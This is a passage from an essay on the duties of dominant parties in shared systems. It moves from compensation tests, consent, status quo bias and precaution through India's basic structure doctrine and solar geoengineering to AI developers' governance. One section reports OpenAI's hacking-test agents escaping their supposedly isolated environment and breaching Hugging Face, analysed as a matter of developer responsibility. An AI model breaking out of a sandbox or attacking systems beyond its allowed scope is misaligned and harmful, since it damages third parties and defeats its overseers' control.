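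Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which had taxed imported grain and kept landlords' rents high. He thought economists could recommend such a change because it raised total income enough to make everyone better off. Whether to compensate the landlords was, in his view, a political question. This is a reasonable limit on what economists should claim, but it means passing the test cannot justify a change to the people who lose from it.

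A defender of the test can answer that losses even out over many reforms, so the farmers who lose from a dam this year may gain from a road next year. This is plausible if different people propose the reforms, but much less so if one dominant party chooses them all, because that party will tend to choose reforms that benefit itself.

The test also needs a figure for the farmers' loss, which can depend on how the question is asked. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which students randomly received either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar and could then swap. About half should have wanted the other gift, but roughly 90% kept the one they had. Farmers might similarly pay no more than 60 to keep their water but demand 100 to give it up. In that case, the farmers cannot offer enough to stop Project A if the upstream party owns the water, but the upstream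 party cannot afford the farmers' consent if the farmers own it. The test then gives no answer until someone has settled who is entitled to the water.

No payment can make up for some losses. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and destroy his wealth, and later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as before. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, points out that Job still has reason to regret what happened, because new children do not replace the dead ones. A farmer who loses a cow, by contrast, can usually buy another. If Project A floods the farmers' family graves, compensation may make the farmers richer without restoring what they lost.

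A loss without a price can still be worth accepting. Governments build roads knowing that some people will die on them. But the improver cannot justify such a loss by subtracting 60 from 90, and has to argue directly that electricity for the villages matters more than the graves.

### What might stand in for consent

The closest substitute for each person's consent is an actual agreement, such as a treaty that the farmers' government signs for them. But an agreement means little if those who make it have no acceptable alternative. Farmers who expect to lose the water anyway may accept 10 for it. Locke thought that people who remain in a country tacitly consent to its government. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume replied that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard if he can leave only by jumping into the sea. People who share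 a system with a dominant party are in a similar position because they cannot easily leave it.

A fair procedure, such as a vote, binds even people who disagree with the result, because they had the same say as everyone else. But an equal say may never change the result. If 700 upstream villagers and 300 farmers vote on each project and everyone votes for their own side, the farmers lose every time. Someone also has to decide beforehand who may vote, and that choice may determine the result.

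Hypothetical consent avoids both difficulties because nobody has to be asked. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. In the river case, someone would choose without knowing whether they will be the upstream party or the farmers. With an even chance of each, Project A offers a gain of 90 or a loss of 60, for an average gain of 15. The economist John Harsanyi thought a rational person would go by the average, and so would accept the project. Rawls thought people would protect themselves against the worst position, which suggests refusing it if the farmers are already the poorest.

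The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose an owner would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not entitle anyone to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Imagined choices can help people judge whether an arrangement is fair, but they do not show that anyone accepted it. Relying on them is especially risky when the dominant party decides what the others would have chosen.

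Compensation protects the farmers' wealth without giving them a choice. Governments use it when they force people to sell land for a railway. The payment usually follows the market price, so a family that would never have sold its home of forty years may still be worse off. A forced sale also prevents the farmers from bargaining for a share of the profit. If the upstream party pays them exactly 60 for Project A, it keeps the whole joint gain of 30, some of which they might have won by negotiating.

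These substitutes work better together than alone. A procedure in which the farmers take part can decide whether Project A goes ahead, and compensation can keep the majority from leaving the farmers worse off. Neither is enough when money cannot make up for a loss, so a fair procedure should require much stronger reasons before allowing such a loss.

### Bias towards the existing system

Someone who wants to improve a shared system may suspect that people who resist a good change simply prefer what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord call this status quo bias when the preference is irrational. They cite a study that offered two groups of Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. One group had reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% chose to keep their service and 5.7% chose the second group's. In the second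 group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the first group's.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. People who think a change in one direction would be bad overall should consider a change in the opposite direction. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why neither change would improve matters. Bostrom and Ord reason that very few of the levels something could have are so good that a small step either way makes things worse, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one of them. Their main example is a safe way to raise human intelligence, which many people oppose although they would also oppose lowering intelligence.

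The farmers might fail this test if they oppose any change in the river's dry-season flow, up or down. But they have a good answer if they chose their crops and dug their ditches to suit the present flow, because then it's no coincidence that the flow suits them. Bostrom and Ord accept similar answers. Evolution may already have found the best size for the human heart, for instance, and the United States might not gain enough from the metric system to repay the cost of switching. The risk of a bad result can also be a good reason to leave things alone if it outweighs the chance of an unexpectedly good one.

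To allow for such reasons, they add a double reversal test. Suppose people oppose a dam that would raise the dry-season flow by a tenth. A long drought then threatens to lower the flow by a tenth, so they agree to build the dam to keep the flow steady. Years later the drought ends, and the flow will rise above its old level unless someone removes the dam. If people would rather keep it, that is a strong reason to think the dam would have been worth building even without the drought.

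Bostrom and Ord apply these tests to judgments about overall consequences and leave open whether people also have rights that limit what others may do to achieve good results. The farmers may agree that Project A does more good than harm and still object to the burden it places on them. They pass the reversal test easily because they never claimed the present flow was best for everybody.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought some resistance to improvement was justified. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. He argued that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it. They may also value it for its special relation to them, as a bride values her wedding dress.

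*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the first idea with Michelangelo's David. In its example, Michelangelo could have used the stone for an even better statue of Eve, but only by destroying David. Someone who cared only about total beauty would tell him to do it. On Cohen's view, this would treat David as a mere container for beauty.

Cohen allowed that a much better replacement could justify a loss, though people should still regret it, and he held that justice always outweighs the bias. If the villagers' lack of electricity is unjust, the farmers can make little use of his argument against Project A. He also distinguished between changing what a thing is and changing how it is. All Souls, his Oxford college, could acquire electricity and remain the same college. Pugh and colleagues suggest that turning its chapel into a gym would threaten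 its identity.

In a passage quoted in *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), Cohen declines to say how much weight the bias should have against other considerations. *Finding Oneself in the Other* (Bader, 2013), a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, raises a further difficulty if the bias works by giving existing things extra value. Suppose an old garden is worth 100, and whichever garden exists gets a bonus of 25. A new garden worth 110 should not replace it, but one worth 130 should. If someone wrongly plants the garden worth 110, it then counts for 135, so the garden worth 130 should no longer replace it. A dominant party could exploit this by making a bad alteration and then defending it as part of the heritage.

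Bader suggests instead that existing things have a status others must respect. Two other accounts are easier for an improver to accept. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) bases the reason to preserve things on people's attachment to them and the pain of breaking it. In *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass notes that someone who judges acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating a thing's history as part of its value. On either account, an honest improver has to add these losses to the 60 before comparing it with the 90.

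Cohen denied that the reversal test applied to his view, because Bostrom and Ord limit it to consequences and he objected to treating valuable things as means. Nebel disagrees, since keeping a valuable thing can itself make an outcome better. He thinks Cohen's principle gives people a reason that can meet the test, though other reasons may outweigh it. This seems right, and it removes most of the conflict. Bostrom and Ord require a reason for preferring the status quo, and Cohen offers one that applies only where the status quo contains something worth keeping. Farmers on ancient rice terraces could use this reason, but the electricity customers hardly could, because nobody has reason to cherish a particular rate of power cuts.

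Bostrom and Ord still disagree with Cohen when a gain and a loss are equal. They would regard the change as neutral, while Cohen would oppose it if it destroyed something valuable. But neither view settles who may decide. Cohen's reason would count against flooding the terraces even if every farmer had agreed to sell them, and it would not protect a farmer whose ditches were new and ugly.

### India's basic structure doctrine

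Indian constitutional law contains a distinction like the one Cohen drew for his college. Under Article 368, Parliament can amend the constitution if two thirds of the members voting in each house agree and they form a majority of that house's total membership. Some amendments also need the approval of half the state legislatures. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the head of a Hindu monastery challenged land reforms that threatened its property, along with several amendments that protected such laws. The Supreme Court ruled seven to six that Parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not alter its basic structure.

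Justice H. R. Khanna, whose vote decided the case, reasoned that a constitution must survive amendment with its identity intact. On this reasoning, the power to amend it does not include the power to destroy it, just as permission to renovate a house does not include permission to knock it down. The weakness of this reasoning is that Article 368 contains no such limit, whereas Germany's 1949 constitution lists principles that no amendment may affect. The Indian judges had to infer any limit from the word "amendment" and the constitution as a whole, and six of them thought there was none.

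Events soon showed why a limit on Parliament's power to amend the constitution might be useful. In June 1975 Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency and jailed many of its opponents. Two months later, while a case about Gandhi's own election was under way, Parliament amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing the prime minister's election. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment but upheld her election. In 1976 Parliament passed the Forty-second Amendment, which barred courts from questioning any constitutional amendment and declared that Parliament's power to amend had no limits.

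In *Minerva Mills* (1980), the Supreme Court of India held both provisions void. It reasoned that the holder of a limited power cannot use that power to make it unlimited. In Hohfeld's terms, Parliament had a disability, much as the Illinois legislature did when it tried to give away Chicago's harbour. A larger majority could not remove Parliament's disability. The Court also struck down a provision that let laws pursuing the constitution's social goals override certain fundamental rights.

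India's Parliament could also avoid the courts by adding ordinary laws to the constitution's Ninth Schedule, which shielded them from challenge. In 2007 a bench under Chief Justice Sabharwal ruled that courts could use the basic structure doctrine to review any law added after the *Kesavananda* judgment.

Hungary had no such rule, and in 2013 Fidesz used its two-thirds majority in parliament to confine the constitutional court to checking whether an amendment had followed the correct procedure. The reasoning in *Minerva Mills* would have given the court grounds to reject this restriction.

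The main objection is that the doctrine gives judges the last word. No text lists the features that make up India's basic structure, so the Court decides what they are, and Parliament cannot overrule it by amendment. AZB & Partners' *Basic Instinct* (2019) describes *Kesavananda* as part of a struggle for constitutional supremacy between judges and legislature. The judges had a stake in the outcome. Their interest was even clearer in 2015, when the Supreme Court struck down an amendment that would have given politicians and other outsiders a say in choosing judges. Parliament had passed it almost unanimously, and more than half the states had approved it. The Court held that the amendment damaged judicial independence, but the ruling also kept the senior judges in control of appointments.

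Defenders can reply that judges can only block an amendment, whereas a government that controls Parliament can rewrite the constitution to keep itself in office. This reply is convincing when the Court protects elections or access to the courts, because citizens need both to remove a bad government, but much less so when the Court protects its own role in choosing its members.

Sweden limits its majorities without giving judges such a veto. Parliament must normally pass a constitutional amendment twice in the same words, with a general election between the two votes, so voters can remove the majority before the change takes effect. This answers the complaint about judges, but it works only if the election is fair. A majority that can redraw districts or silence broadcasters by ordinary law may do so before the election.

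## Irreversible changes and uncertain judgment

So far, everyone has known in advance what Projects A and B would do. Parties that alter real rivers have to estimate the results, and some mistakes are permanent. If a dam wipes out a fish species, nobody can reverse that the way a later majority can repeal a bad constitutional amendment. A dominant party may therefore have reason to delay a change that looks good on the evidence it has.

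### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when the development would be irreversible and better information will arrive later. They showed that leaving the area alone has an extra value, because people can still use that information when it comes. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

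Suppose the upstream party is considering Project C, which would permanently change the river's course. The project has a 60% chance of benefiting the two sides by a combined 100 and a 40% chance of harming them by a combined 120. Going ahead now is worth 60 minus 48, or 12 on average. A survey would delay the project, for a total loss of 10, but it would reveal which outcome to expect. If the survey shows that the project would be harmful, the upstream party leaves the river alone. Waiting is therefore worth 60 minus 10, or 50 on average.

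The survey is valuable because it removes the expected loss of 48. Waiting for it is not worthwhile if the delay costs more than that. Waiting is also not worthwhile if the survey provides no new information, because the upstream party then spends 10 and still faces the same risk. The table compares these cases with two others.

| Situation | Act now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Survey costs 10 and reveals the answer | 12 | 50 |
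| Survey costs 50 and reveals the answer | 12 | 10 |
| Survey costs 10 and reveals nothing | 12 | 2 |
| Survey costs 10 and is right 80% of the time | 12 | 28.4 |
| Survey costs 10, but the project can be undone, which limits the loss to 20 | 52 | 50 |

In the last row, the upstream party does slightly better by trying the project and undoing it if it fails. The case for waiting therefore depends on permanence as well as uncertainty. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, since every figure is a plain average.

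Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Sometimes the only way to learn what a change does is to make it. In that case people learn nothing by waiting, and the best course may be a trial small enough to reverse.

The figures also include everyone's gains and losses, whereas a dominant party might count only its own. Suppose the upstream party pays for the survey and would receive the whole gain of 100 but bear only 20 of the possible loss. It expects 52 from acting now and 50 from waiting, so it skips the survey. The farmers, who would bear the other 100, would want it to wait.

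### When any one of several parties can act

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits, and it took only one person who thought it was a good idea.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the story to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. If each of *N* parties can make a harmful change, and each independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be good, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If each party has a 10% chance of error, this is about 41% with five parties and about 88% with twenty.

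Each party in this model is careful and wants what is best for everyone, and the average of their estimates may be accurate. But the most optimistic party makes the decision for the rest. With vetoes, the most pessimistic party can instead stop a change that would have been good. The paper gives the Security Council as an example.

Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", which tells each party to become less willing to act alone, or to block alone, until the group as a whole no longer leans either way. They describe three ways to follow it:

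- **Talk first.** The parties share their data and reasoning, which may end the disagreement. This is sometimes slow, and it can be dangerous when the information itself is the hazard, as with a method for making a virus more infectious.
- **Discount one's own optimism.** A party's decision to act matters only if everyone else has decided against it, so it should ask what the change is probably worth if all the others have judged it harmful. In one version of the model, where a typical error is 1 unit, a party should act only if it puts the value above 0.54 when there are two parties, and above 1 when there are four.
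- **Defer in action.** The parties keep their opinions but follow an existing law, hold a majority vote or, if they can't communicate, act only if they think a majority would approve.

Voting works well in the five-party example. Suppose each party also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good change to be harmful.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful change goes ahead | Chance that a good change fails |
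|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| One party chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five together | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures assume that the parties make mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same study, they are right or wrong together, and the chance of error is 10% under every rule.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents who ignored their peers were behind much of what people now regard as progress. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may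 have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

The historical objection is a good reason to protect people who publish unpopular ideas, because others can reject an idea that turns out to be wrong. It is a much weaker reason to allow permanent changes to a shared system, because no one can undo a mistake like Austin's release of rabbits.

### When only one party can act

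An upstream state that alone can alter a river corresponds to the second row of the table. Its chance of making the harmful change is 10%, compared with 41% for five independent parties. A single dominant party is safer than several in this respect because no one else can act on a mistaken judgment.

If each party has a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful change, a party that decides alone is more than ten times as likely to go ahead with it as a majority of five. The majority is safer because four other judgments can outweigh one mistake, a check that the lone party lacks. The lone party's risk also grows as it makes more decisions. A state that considers ten harmful projects, with a 10% chance of misjudging each, has a 65% chance of building at least one.

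The remedy of a majority vote needs adjusting when one party is dominant, because Bostrom and colleagues mostly discuss a vote among those able to act, and here only one party can. They also suggest that the vote could include everyone affected, or everyone competent to judge, but they do not settle who should be included. They note that some parties cannot act only because they thought the change unwise and never prepared for it, so leaving them out would favour those who want the change. For a dominant party, consulting one of these wider groups is the only version of the remedy that could correct its mistakes. The group could include independent engineers as well as the farmers.

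### Weak and strong precaution

Many environmental treaties and policies contain a precautionary principle, but the name covers two different rules. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. For example, an upstream state could not refuse to build a fish pass merely because biologists were only fairly sure that its dam would kill the fish. The state could still weigh the costs, and the principle would not forbid the dam.

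The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, contains a strong version. Under it, anyone proposing an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature must show that the benefits outweigh the damage, and the activity should not proceed while its possible harms are poorly understood. This would stop Project C until someone had done the survey and put the burden of proof on the upstream party.

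The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids too much. Suppose a flood dam might wipe out a fish species, but without it a flood might drown a town. Each course risks irreversible harm, so a rule against such risks forbids both. Taking precautions can also commit a government permanently. The OECD notes that money spent on equipment with only one use is hard to recover.

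The objection defeats a rule that looks only at the risks of acting, but not the case for waiting, because delay is often less permanent than action. A state that postpones a dam can usually build it next year. The calculation can include the risk that the opportunity disappears. If there is a 50% chance that Project C becomes impossible during the survey, waiting is worth half of 60, minus 10, or 20, which is still more than the 12 from acting now. Acting becomes better only when that chance exceeds about 63%. Any harm that people suffer during the delay also counts against waiting, so a town in immediate danger of flooding may justify building at once.

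Such calculations need probabilities, which people don't always have. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested in 2006 that the strong response, choosing whichever option has the least bad worst outcome, suits a narrower set of cases, in which nobody can estimate the odds reliably, some of the outcomes are unacceptable, and people would give up little that they care about by playing safe. This principle is more defensible than a general ban on uncertain projects, but it helps little when every option has an unacceptable worst outcome.

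### The Inter-American Court on irreversible damage

In *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), an advisory opinion requested by Chile and Colombia, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the ban on causing massive and irreversible damage to the environment is *jus cogens*, a rule so fundamental that states cannot set it aside even by agreement. The prohibitions of genocide and slavery have the same status. A treaty that conflicts with such a rule is void, and all states must cooperate to end breaches of it.

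States have what Hohfeld called a disability here. They lack the legal power to make the damage lawful, even with consent and compensation. But the rule is narrow. *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025), a Columbia Law School post by the international lawyer Markus Gehring, lists the Court's examples, which include the irreversible loss of primary forests and the mass extinction of species. The rule would probably not cover a dam that ruins one valley.

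The Court reasoned that human rights depend on a habitable planet. International law already bans some violations of those rights absolutely, and that protection would be ineffective if states could lawfully destroy the conditions needed to enjoy any rights.

Three of the seven judges disagreed. In *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernández López*, the Court's president, Hernández López (2025), argued that a rule becomes *jus cogens* only when the community of states accepts it as such, and that states have not accepted this one. She added that environmental law generally works by balancing, allowing some damage for legitimate purposes after an impact assessment, whereas no purpose justifies torture. In her view the duty is at most *erga omnes*: each state owes it to all the others, but that status does not prevent states from setting it aside.

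Cerqueira, in *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)*, also finds the majority's reasoning weak. He cites another dissenter, Judge Pérez Goldberg, who pointed out that the same court had described the rule in November 2023 as still gaining recognition, and asked how it could have gained that recognition so soon afterwards. When the International Court of Justice gave its own climate opinion a few weeks later, it called the duties *erga omnes* and did not mention *jus cogens*.

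Gehring defends the result by arguing that a threat to human existence calls for a more flexible test of acceptance, though he concedes that several states openly contested the idea before the International Court of Justice. The dissenters have the better argument about present law, because the majority showed why such a rule would be valuable but not that states have accepted it.

The opinion also applies the precautionary principle to measures meant to help. States must not authorise a climate adaptation plan that could damage ecosystems unless an impact assessment has first shown that the plan is viable.

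### Solar geoengineering

Some scientists and investors want to develop a way to cool the planet. In the best-known method, aircraft would spread tiny reflective particles through the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, so that less sunlight reached the ground. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two after it erupted in 1991.

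Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles would not remove any greenhouse gas. Winds would carry them around the world, and IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reports that they could shift regional weather enough to ruin harvests. A state that cooled its own cities might therefore change rainfall on another continent, where nobody could opt out.

A single season of spraying is largely reversible, because the particles fall out of the air within a few years. Stopping becomes more dangerous the longer spraying hides the effect of rising emissions. If a war or a financial collapse ended the spraying after decades, the hidden warming would return quickly, which scientists call termination shock. If the particles had been holding back a degree of warming, much of it could return within about a decade, several times as fast as the planet is warming now.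 Farmers and ecosystems would have little time to adapt.

Those in charge could avoid the shock by reducing the spraying slowly, and other countries could take over if one had to stop. But other countries can take over only if several parties are able to cool the planet, which again raises the problem of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries with this ability, where nineteen decide against using it and one goes ahead.

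The number of parties able to geoengineer the planet may be small. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate. If so, the main risk is a mistaken or self-interested decision by a powerful state. In *Planetary Power* (2026), Lazard sees states and companies increasingly pursuing the technology for strategic advantage. The model of the curse assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, but in a real rivalry a country might go ahead even if it correctly judged that the effects would be harmful overall.

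Supporters of research can cite the weak version of precaution, since uncertainty about warming is no excuse for neglecting a possible remedy, while opponents can cite the strong version, since nobody understands the side effects well. The value of waiting doesn't settle the matter either, because some damage from warming is permanent, but it does support learning more before anyone commits to decades of spraying.

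Researchers at Harvard University planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon some 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. The first flight, planned for 2021 over northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

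The physical risk from SCoPEx was tiny, and the argument about waiting supports a small, reversible trial when computer models can't supply the answer. The objectors worried about where the research would lead. Once people have built equipment, careers and companies around a technology, it is harder to abandon. That is a reason to let outsiders decide at each stage whether research continues, but a weak reason to stop a small experiment whose results would have been public.

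Private companies have since taken a larger part in the field. DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026) describes growing interest from investors in a technology that few rules cover. Make Sunsets, a small American company, launches balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". Its early releases in Mexico in 2022 had no official permission. By December 2026 it had 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

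Stardust Solutions is much better funded. Three Israeli physicists founded it in 2023, and it has raised $75 million, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). It is developing its own particles, along with systems to spread and monitor them, and hopes to sell the technology to governments. Stardust's target for a working system is 2030, according to Heatmap News' *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*.

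For years Stardust kept its particle secret, so outsiders could not check its safety claims. In April 2026 it published 14 pages of safety principles (Hiar, 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). The following month it revealed that the particles were silica and outlined its technology in six studies it planned to submit for peer review (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). Independent scientists can now begin to test its claims, but the company wrote the standards by which it asks others to judge it.

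Reports differ on when Stardust will begin outdoor tests. IO+ wrote in March 2026 that the company planned its first as early as April. But Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026) reports that Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, promised no field tests until specific regulations exist. He has compared the rules he wants to those for medicines, under which a company cannot approve its own drug.

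No international body has that role for the stratosphere. IO+ describes a de facto moratorium on large-scale geoengineering under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, but the moratorium does not explicitly forbid small commercial experiments. The United States, where Stardust is registered, never joined the treaty. A government that bought the system would still have to take care to avoid causing significant harm to other states.

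Yedvab also says that Stardust won't deploy its technology until governments authorise it. How much this protects people depends on which governments he means. If approval from the government hiring Stardust is enough, one country could authorise a change to everyone's sunlight, and the company would be paid to carry it out.

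## What AI developers control and the duties they are under

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready and who may use it. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Stardust, by contrast, has promised to wait for governments before it alters sunlight.

Competition between these companies seems to rule out dominance. A business that dislikes Anthropic's terms can buy from OpenAI or Google, so none of them is obviously independent enough of its customers to count as dominant under European competition law.

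But the shared system that a developer can change is often outside the AI market. Hospitals, banks and power companies run on the same operating systems, browsers and free software libraries, and a model that finds security flaws in these programs affects the safety of everyone who uses them. A hospital that has never bought anything from Anthropic can't take its business elsewhere or stop a release, so Anthropic is a dominant party in relation to that hospital, however many rivals Anthropic has.

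Rivals do limit what a developer can achieve by holding back. An upstream state that leaves its gate open can be fairly sure the water will reach the farmers, but a developer that withholds a dangerous model protects the hospital only until a competitor builds a similar one. Like the parties in the unilateralist's curse, a developer can alter the system alone but needs the others' restraint to preserve it. A duty not to cause damage therefore fits a developer better than a duty to guarantee the system's safety.

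### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and browser. Such a model could help maintainers repair their software, but could also help criminals break into it. Anthropic limited access to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It later cited this decision to investors as an example of restraint for safety's sake, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

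The restriction helped many people who never had access. Once Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update is safer. But by choosing the partners, Anthropic decided whose software would become safer first. A bank with access can search its own systems months before a bank without it. A hospital may also depend on a small program that two volunteers maintain, and if nobody with access examines that program, its flaws will stay unfixed and the next model can find them.

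Goodin's principle supports the restriction, because the people who depend on the software could not have protected themselves from a sudden general release. Pettit would still object that their safety depended on a choice they could neither make nor contest. Anthropic could reply that somebody had to choose and that no American agency had the job of licensing such models. In *Hilti*, by contrast, the European court told a dominant firm to leave product safety to the British authorities. The lack of such an agency is a good reason for Anthropic to have made the decision, but it doesn't show that Anthropic chose the right partners or that those it left out should have had no way to appeal.

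### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Intruders broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the breach on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that the intruders had probably been its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in an environment it believed was isolated. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

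Miller's kinds of responsibility fall on different parties here, as they did after the mining spill. The agents set the harm in motion, but they own nothing and no court can try them. OpenAI has outcome responsibility because it chose to run the test and wanted the results. Whether it also deserves blame depends on how much care it took, especially on whether its engineers should have expected the isolation to fail. The International Court of Justice expects more care from states with more knowledge and better means. By the same reasoning, OpenAI should have foreseen more than a university laboratory could have.

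OpenAI was also the party best able to stop the agents, yet it didn't discover that they were probably responsible until nine days after the attack began. In the earlier examples, the dominant party always made a decision, such as closing a gate or withdrawing a joint ski ticket, but OpenAI never decided to enter Hugging Face's systems. A duty that applied only when a company chose to release a model would not have protected Hugging Face, so a developer's duty of care has to cover its tests as well.

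After the breach, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and an American senator opened an inquiry. Neither step gave Hugging Face or its users any control over OpenAI's next test.

### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI published a charter in 2018 that says "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and is now its chief executive, wrote most of the charter while working at OpenAI, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its directors had no fiduciary duty to increase shareholders' profits.

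Taken literally, the charter made OpenAI a trustee for everyone alive. Nobody could have sued as a beneficiary of such a trust, and a company with a duty to eight billion people can defend almost any decision as good for some of them. The Canadian court saw the same difficulty with governments. The charter's sentence mattered mainly as an instruction to OpenAI's own board.

The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. In Hohfeld's terms, the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but lacked the practical ability to make the dismissal last.

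OpenAI restructured on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new company, OpenAI Group, along with the power to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft received about 27%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, agreed not to oppose the change, on conditions. One was that the Foundation's safety committee could halt the release of a model.

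OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. On safety and security, however, the directors must consider only this mission, not shareholders' interests (CNA, *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*).

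OpenAI kept its 2018 charter when it restructured, but the document that binds its directors is now the certificate of incorporation. The certificate retains something like the old duty to humanity for one class of decisions, which includes many of those that matter most to outsiders. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because investors needed the income would breach that duty, though the directors usually judge whether a model is dangerous.

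Nearly every director of the OpenAI Foundation also sits on the company's board, according to Fortune (2026), so the directors are mostly overseeing themselves. Fried, a critic quoted in Fortune, argues that such an arrangement has to work for decades, including under leaders less congenial than today's. He is less troubled that OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement. He seems right, because a rule requiring directors to ignore shareholders when deciding about safety matters more than one word in a mission statement.

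In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model amid security concerns. This shows that the company will sometimes give up income for safety, but it doesn't show whether the certificate influenced the decision.

### Why *Musk v. OpenAI* left the main question open

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it money in its early years. He sued it in 2024, arguing among other things that his donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI breached it by turning towards profit. If he was right, OpenAI held part of its assets for a charitable purpose and could not convert them to private use, just as the trustee in *Keech* could not keep the market lease for himself.

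The case ended in May 2026, when the judge accepted the jury's finding that Musk had sued after the legal deadline. The court didn't have to decide whether his claim was sound, so the ruling doesn't establish whether OpenAI betrayed its donors.

Musk said he would appeal. To win on this ground, he would first have to show that he sued in time, and winning would probably lead to another hearing rather than a finding of breach. State attorneys general normally enforce charitable trusts for the public, and California's and Delaware's had already chosen to negotiate with OpenAI.

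### Who appoints Anthropic's directors

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the documents for that sale describe who controls it.

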